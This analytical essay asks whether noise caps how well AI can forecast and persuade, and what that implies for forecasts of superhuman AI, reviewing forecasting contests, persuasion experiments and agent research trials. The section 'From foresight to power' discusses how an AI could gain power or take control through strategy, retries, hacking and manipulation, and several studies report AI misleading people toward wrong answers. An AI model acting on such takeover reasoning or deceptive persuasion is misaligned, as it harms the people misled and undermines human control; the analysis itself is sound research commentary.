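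The first row is more interesting because the size of its gain comes from Reeves's own study. Reeves expects AI to become slightly superhuman at forecasting, and a move from 50% to 54% could fit that description. The two men may therefore disagree more about whether the gain matters than about its likely size. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim has the same problem, because they never put a number on "meaningfully".

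### Profits from trading

Some AI companies say they already have a large lead. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25%.

We mostly hear from people with such stories, rather than from those who lost their $35. At fair odds, a trader with no skill has at most about a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that much, whatever their strategy. Any particular person is therefore unlikely to do it by luck alone, but it is much more likely that someone will if enough people try.

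Even genuine profits wouldn't show that AI forecasts better than the best people. A trader only has to beat the person on the other side of the bet, who is often a sports fan. Alexander points out that the best human forecasters probably beat the markets too, but they need hours to find each opportunity, while a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already made most of the easy profits and similar bots were competing for the rest.

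### What would decide it

The clearest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be a lasting lead for AI over teams of professionals, on shared questions whose answers nobody could yet know. On evenly balanced questions, an AI as good as the one in Alexander's first row would beat the professionals by about 4 points a question. If scores kept varying as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need about 160 shared questions, or less than two seasons, to have a good chance of detecting that lead. Detecting a 1-point lead would take about 2,600 questions, or most of a decade, but a lead that small would hardly refute a prediction about meaningful differences.

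Whether the lead kept growing as models improved would also matter, but the results so far are too noisy to tell. *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that frontier models gain about 0.9 points a month on a similar scale, which would be 3 to 4 points from spring to summer. The bots gained 1 point, but with luck making up the difference, their true improvement could easily have been 3 to 4 points, or zero.

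If AI only matched the professionals for several years while becoming far better at other kinds of research and reasoning, Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation would look strong, though not proved, since both might lack the same information. If AI's lead grew to 10 points and then stopped growing, they would be wrong that the best human forecasters are already near the limit, but possibly right that noise sets a fairly low limit on accuracy.

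### Distant and conditional questions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions that resolve within months. In Tetlock's original study of political experts, accuracy declined towards chance about five years out, as he and Dan Gardner write in *Superforecasting* (2015). Chaos may be part of the reason, because it limits what anyone could know about the distant future. But the experts may also have overlooked useful information, so their failure doesn't show that a machine would fail too. The decline also depends on the subject. Tetlock and three colleagues reported in 2023 that specialists beat generalists on forecasts of up to 25 years about which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not about border changes.

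Nobody can quickly check whether AI does better over such periods. When Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of common colds in America would halve by 2040, they gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5% to 10%. This agreement is evidence that the AI estimates are accurate only if the superforecaster's estimate is right.

Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else happens first, such as whether the stock market is more likely to crash if the Democrats win an election. They are often more useful than ordinary forecasts, but many can't be scored because the condition never comes true. In tests about a year before Alexander's November article, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The specialists Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional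 questions.

Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone making a decision. Suppose a recession under a Republican president makes voters turn to the Democrats. The economy is then likely to be bad after a Democratic win, although the Democrats didn't cause it. To find out what a Democratic win would change, a forecaster has to compare futures that differ only in who wins, but only one of those futures will happen.

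The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get around this with Freeciv, a free computer game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build rival societies over thousands of years. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it as many times as they like. They could then measure the effect of that decision, as well as the noise, which is how much the outcome varies when they change nothing. Nobody can measure that noise in a real election.

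## What accuracy ceilings mean for forecasts of general superhuman AI

AI now matches the best human forecasters, and noise may keep it from doing much better than they do. Whether such a limit would count against forecasts of general superhuman AI depends on what those forecasts claim, and few claim that AI will beat people at everything.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AIs "better than top human experts at virtually all tasks" will arrive before 2028.

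Both definitions say "virtually all", so an AI could meet them despite noughts and crosses and a dozen other tasks without headroom. The definitions differ on tasks with a little headroom. If people call 62% of trains correctly and the ceiling is 65%, a machine that reaches 65% is better than people but hardly "greatly" better, so on that task it would meet the AI Futures Project's standard and fail Bostrom's. On a task without headroom, it would fail both. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had required only that AI be "at least as good as" top experts, which a tie would satisfy. Lifland and colleagues elsewhere describe the same milestone as automating all white-collar work. A tie is enough for that too, because a bank can replace an analyst with a program that is no more accurate but costs less.

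Ceilings are a bigger problem for the project's definition of artificial superintelligence. This AI must beat the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks. On ForecastBench's index, superforecasters score 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8. If the median professional forecasts like an ordinary person, a superintelligence would have to score about 81. That is very demanding, since it means a Brier score of 0.036, compared with the superforecasters' 0.097. The same requirement is impossible to meet on the scale Alexander uses, where an average person scores 0, a professional forecaster 35 and perfect foresight about 100, because a superintelligence would have to score 105.

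None of these definitions specifies how many exceptions "virtually all" allows, and counting tasks won't settle it, because predicting elections could be one task or a separate task for every country. Which tasks are the exceptions matters more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, avoids the problem with a looser standard. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across "most relevant fields", such as biology, programming and mathematics, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. An AI could meet that standard and still be no better than a good journalist at predicting elections.

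### From foresight to power

A ceiling on forecasting accuracy could still limit what such an AI could do. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. They don't spell out how foresight leads to power, but anyone who wants to win an election or take over a company has to guess how other people will react, usually many times in a row. If those reactions are mostly random, a brilliant planner will guess little better than a competent one.

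Suppose a political plan has ten steps and fails if any step fails. If each step an experienced politician chooses works 80% of the time, the whole plan works 11% of the time. If noise limits every possible planner to 82% per step, the best plan still works only 14% of the time. Chess has no such noise, so a perfect player's moves never fail by chance. An AI could therefore be far better than any human at mathematics but only slightly better than a good politician at politics.

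Bostrom's book lists six "superpowers" that could let an AI take control, including social manipulation and strategy, which covers forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions, about forecasting and persuasion, challenge these two superpowers. They conclude that if their predictions hold, advanced AI will be much easier to control.

The ten-step example assumes the planner can't respond when something goes wrong. If the politician can retry each failed step once, with the same 80% chance, each step works 96% of the time and the whole plan works 66% of the time. This is a far bigger gain than perfect judgement would bring without second attempts. People can try again too, but an AI might notice a failure within minutes and have several alternatives ready. Some plans don't allow a second attempt, such as a coup, whose leaders are usually imprisoned if it fails.

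An agent can also reduce its need for prediction. A farmer with an irrigation system doesn't need to know when it will rain, and a manufacturer that can't tell which supplier will go bankrupt can sign contracts with three. Such precautions take money and attention, so they favour agents that have more of both.

Bostrom's other four superpowers are hacking, technological research, economic productivity and an AI's ability to improve its own intelligence. Social noise doesn't put a low ceiling on most of this work. Whether a program can break into a computer, for example, doesn't depend on how predictable voters are. An AI that could design new weapons or break into power stations would be dangerous even if it forecast elections no better than people do. The argument from foresight therefore leaves most of the routes to power open, which seems to be its most important weakness.

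Forecasts that are no more accurate than human ones can also be worth much more if they are fast and cheap. One of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence is a mind that can do only what a human mind can do, but much faster. A government whose machine only matched professional forecasters could get a forecast for every bridge repair and vaccine order, which no team of professionals has time to provide. But having the machine gives no advantage over a rival who can buy the same one.

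### Small edges and many bets

A small advantage in accuracy can also compound. Suppose an AI wins 52% of its bets at even odds. On a single bet, that is barely distinguishable from tossing a coin. The Kelly rule, which the physicist John Kelly published in 1956, gives the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run. At even odds, a bettor whose chance of winning is p should stake a fraction f = 2p − 1 of their money, which here is 4%. The average growth rate per bet is then

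$$g = p\ln(1+f) + (1-p)\ln(1-f) = 0.52\ln 1.04 + 0.48\ln 0.96 \approx 0.0008$$

or about 0.08%. After 1,000 bets, the typical bettor has 2.2 times as much money as at the start.

Over 1,000 bets, about 27% of such bettors would still lose money through bad luck. Over 10,000 bets, they would typically multiply their money about 3,000-fold, and only about 2% would lose money. The growth rate also rises roughly with the square of the edge, so a bettor who wins 54% of the time would typically multiply their money 25-fold over 1,000 bets.

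The example assumes that somebody keeps accepting the losing side at even odds, but most people would stop long before the ten-thousandth bet. A fee of 4% of each stake would also cancel the 52% bettor's advantage. More importantly, compounding helps those who make many similar decisions, such as insurers, advertisers and perhaps an AI with thousands of copies at work, but it does little for someone whose plan depends on one election.

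### Persuasion experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that someone who had seen only their own village couldn't have predicted a persuader like Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This is a good reason not to assume that the most persuasive person so far has reached the limit, but it isn't evidence of how much people would give up for someone more persuasive.

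*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that early persuasion experiments comparing AI with ordinary people gave mixed results that depended largely on context. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and three colleagues, GPT-4 was more likely than human persuaders to increase people's agreement in conversation. But the study didn't pay anyone more for persuading well or for judging the arguments well.

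Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions. A persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with each quiz taker and argued for the correct answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

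People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when a human argued for the wrong answer and to 55%, nearly twice the drop, when Claude did. Claude's advantage was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point per question. Quiz takers who had seen through one of Claude's false arguments became less willing to follow its later advice.

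Quiz takers who were persuaded to accept false answers lost money, so the experiment comes closer than most to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But they were still trying to earn as much as possible. The experiment tested whether AI can mislead people about facts. Someone asked to hand over her savings has more reason to be suspicious than someone answering a trivia question.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), tested AI against the toughest human opponents so far. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and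 competed for a £1,000 prize. The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
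| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching made no statistically clear difference. No individual persuader reliably beat the AI's average.

The AI lost its whole advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to similar delays and message lengths. Normally it answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and the AI's count fell from about 37 to 12 under these limits. Accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well than all claims together.

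This result partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the best debaters kept up with the AI when both had equal time and space. It also undermines their argument that speed matters in few areas, because speed apparently accounted for most of the AI's advantage in a text conversation. However, participants couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison allows simple automated tools, which would include a file of ready-made paragraphs. Debaters with such a file might have closed much of the gap.

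Machines can also improve in ways other than speed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Models became up to 51% more persuasive with further training aimed at persuasion, and up to 27% more persuasive with better instructions. The models therefore started well below any ceiling, though the same methods also made their statements less accurate.

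### What people will give up

People can change their opinion of a policy without spending any time or money, and the change may be a poor predictor of what they will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI persuaded people to sign real petitions and donate money, but the study found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and on behaviour.

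The debating study also tested donations. Participants received a £1 bonus and talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They then chose how much of the £1 to give to the charity. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The effects on political opinions also mostly faded. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

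Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the £20 donation test applies here too, although giving away 21 pence is a sacrifice of a sort. Larger sums haven't yet provided a better test. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant, and others with nobody. Neither kind of conversation changed what people chose. But ChatGPT and the other participants were giving advice, not making a determined attempt to get the money. The stakes were also smaller than £97 suggests, because if there was one winner among about 450 people, the average sum at stake was roughly 22 pence each.

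Another experiment suggests that an AI's persuasiveness depends on what it is persuading people to do. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) had 1,283 people play a repeated game in small groups, in which contributing helped the group but cost the player. AI assistants could persuade players to contribute more, but the effect faded after a few rounds. When the assistants gave players excuses to be selfish, the effect was larger and lasted longer. Persuading people to make a sacrifice may therefore be harder than persuading them to avoid one, for AIs as well as humans.

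The decisive experiment would give participants a lot to lose, so an ethics committee is unlikely to approve it. Records of real frauds might provide better evidence if investigators could compare how much victims lost to human and AI fraudsters who had approached similar people. AI's lead over experts is well established for changing opinions and raising small donations in text conversations. Until somebody collects evidence from higher-stakes cases, it will remain unknown whether AI also leads in those Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

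### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

By November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were emphasising a different limit, the speed at which people and organisations change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones.

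Their evidence comes from AI research. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' human authors firmly rejected both results. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of one budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised their work, they added caveats instead of trying something new.

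Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Even taken at face value, the failures don't point to a ceiling, because human researchers had made progress on the same questions and the agents had plenty of room to do better.

Noise makes answers harder to verify, though, so it slows learning as well as limiting how well anyone can do a task. A programmer can test new code in seconds and learn exactly where it fails. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 60% chance of winning an election may wait months for the result, and even then one result can't show whether 70% would have been a better forecast.

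In a forecast published on the same day as this essay, Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace even the best human AI researchers at some point in 2027, a much more dramatic conclusion than this essay's. They rely mainly on a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. From this they calculate that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be.

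The two sets of evidence are compatible. AI as Normal Technology cites Amdahl's law, which describes how the slowest part of a job limits the whole. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

If AI does half of the work 100 times as fast, the overall pace only about doubles. A 1.7-fold speed-up requires that speed on only about 42% of the work, and the rest could still be open-ended work that agents do badly. The disagreement is about whether AI will soon be able to do the remaining work, and whether rapid progress requires it. Kapoor and his co-authors admit they don't know the answer to the second question.

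An accuracy ceiling could matter for the AI Futures Project's model, which depends heavily on "research taste". This includes choosing the experiments most likely to be useful, which is a kind of forecasting. If luck largely determines which experiments work, even perfect taste would be only modestly better than a good researcher's, and AI would have to gain most of its advantage by running more experiments. Nobody seems to have measured how much of research success is luck.

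### Forecasts of AI are predictions about people

Forecasts of superhuman AI depend on what investors, governments and the public do, so they have some of the same weaknesses as other social forecasts. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old one had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate for that milestone from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. By November, the forecasters had concluded that AI was already speeding up research by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

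In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable early progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario *AI 2027*, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Most other people underestimated progress, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which looks back over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts less. The experts' smaller errors suggest that superforecasters had missed something knowable. But all of these forecasts were about the same trend, so a single surprise could have made most of them too low at once.

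The technical parts of these forecasts have been more accurate than the social ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly described chatbots, AI agents and the rising cost of training. It was mostly wrong about politics and culture, and Kokotajlo has said he was "probably just wrong" that AI persuasion would shift people's political views. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, and that nobody can predict politics by extrapolating trends.

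Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. But they also recommend slowing it, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies took that advice, the assumption would no longer hold and the forecast could never be tested.
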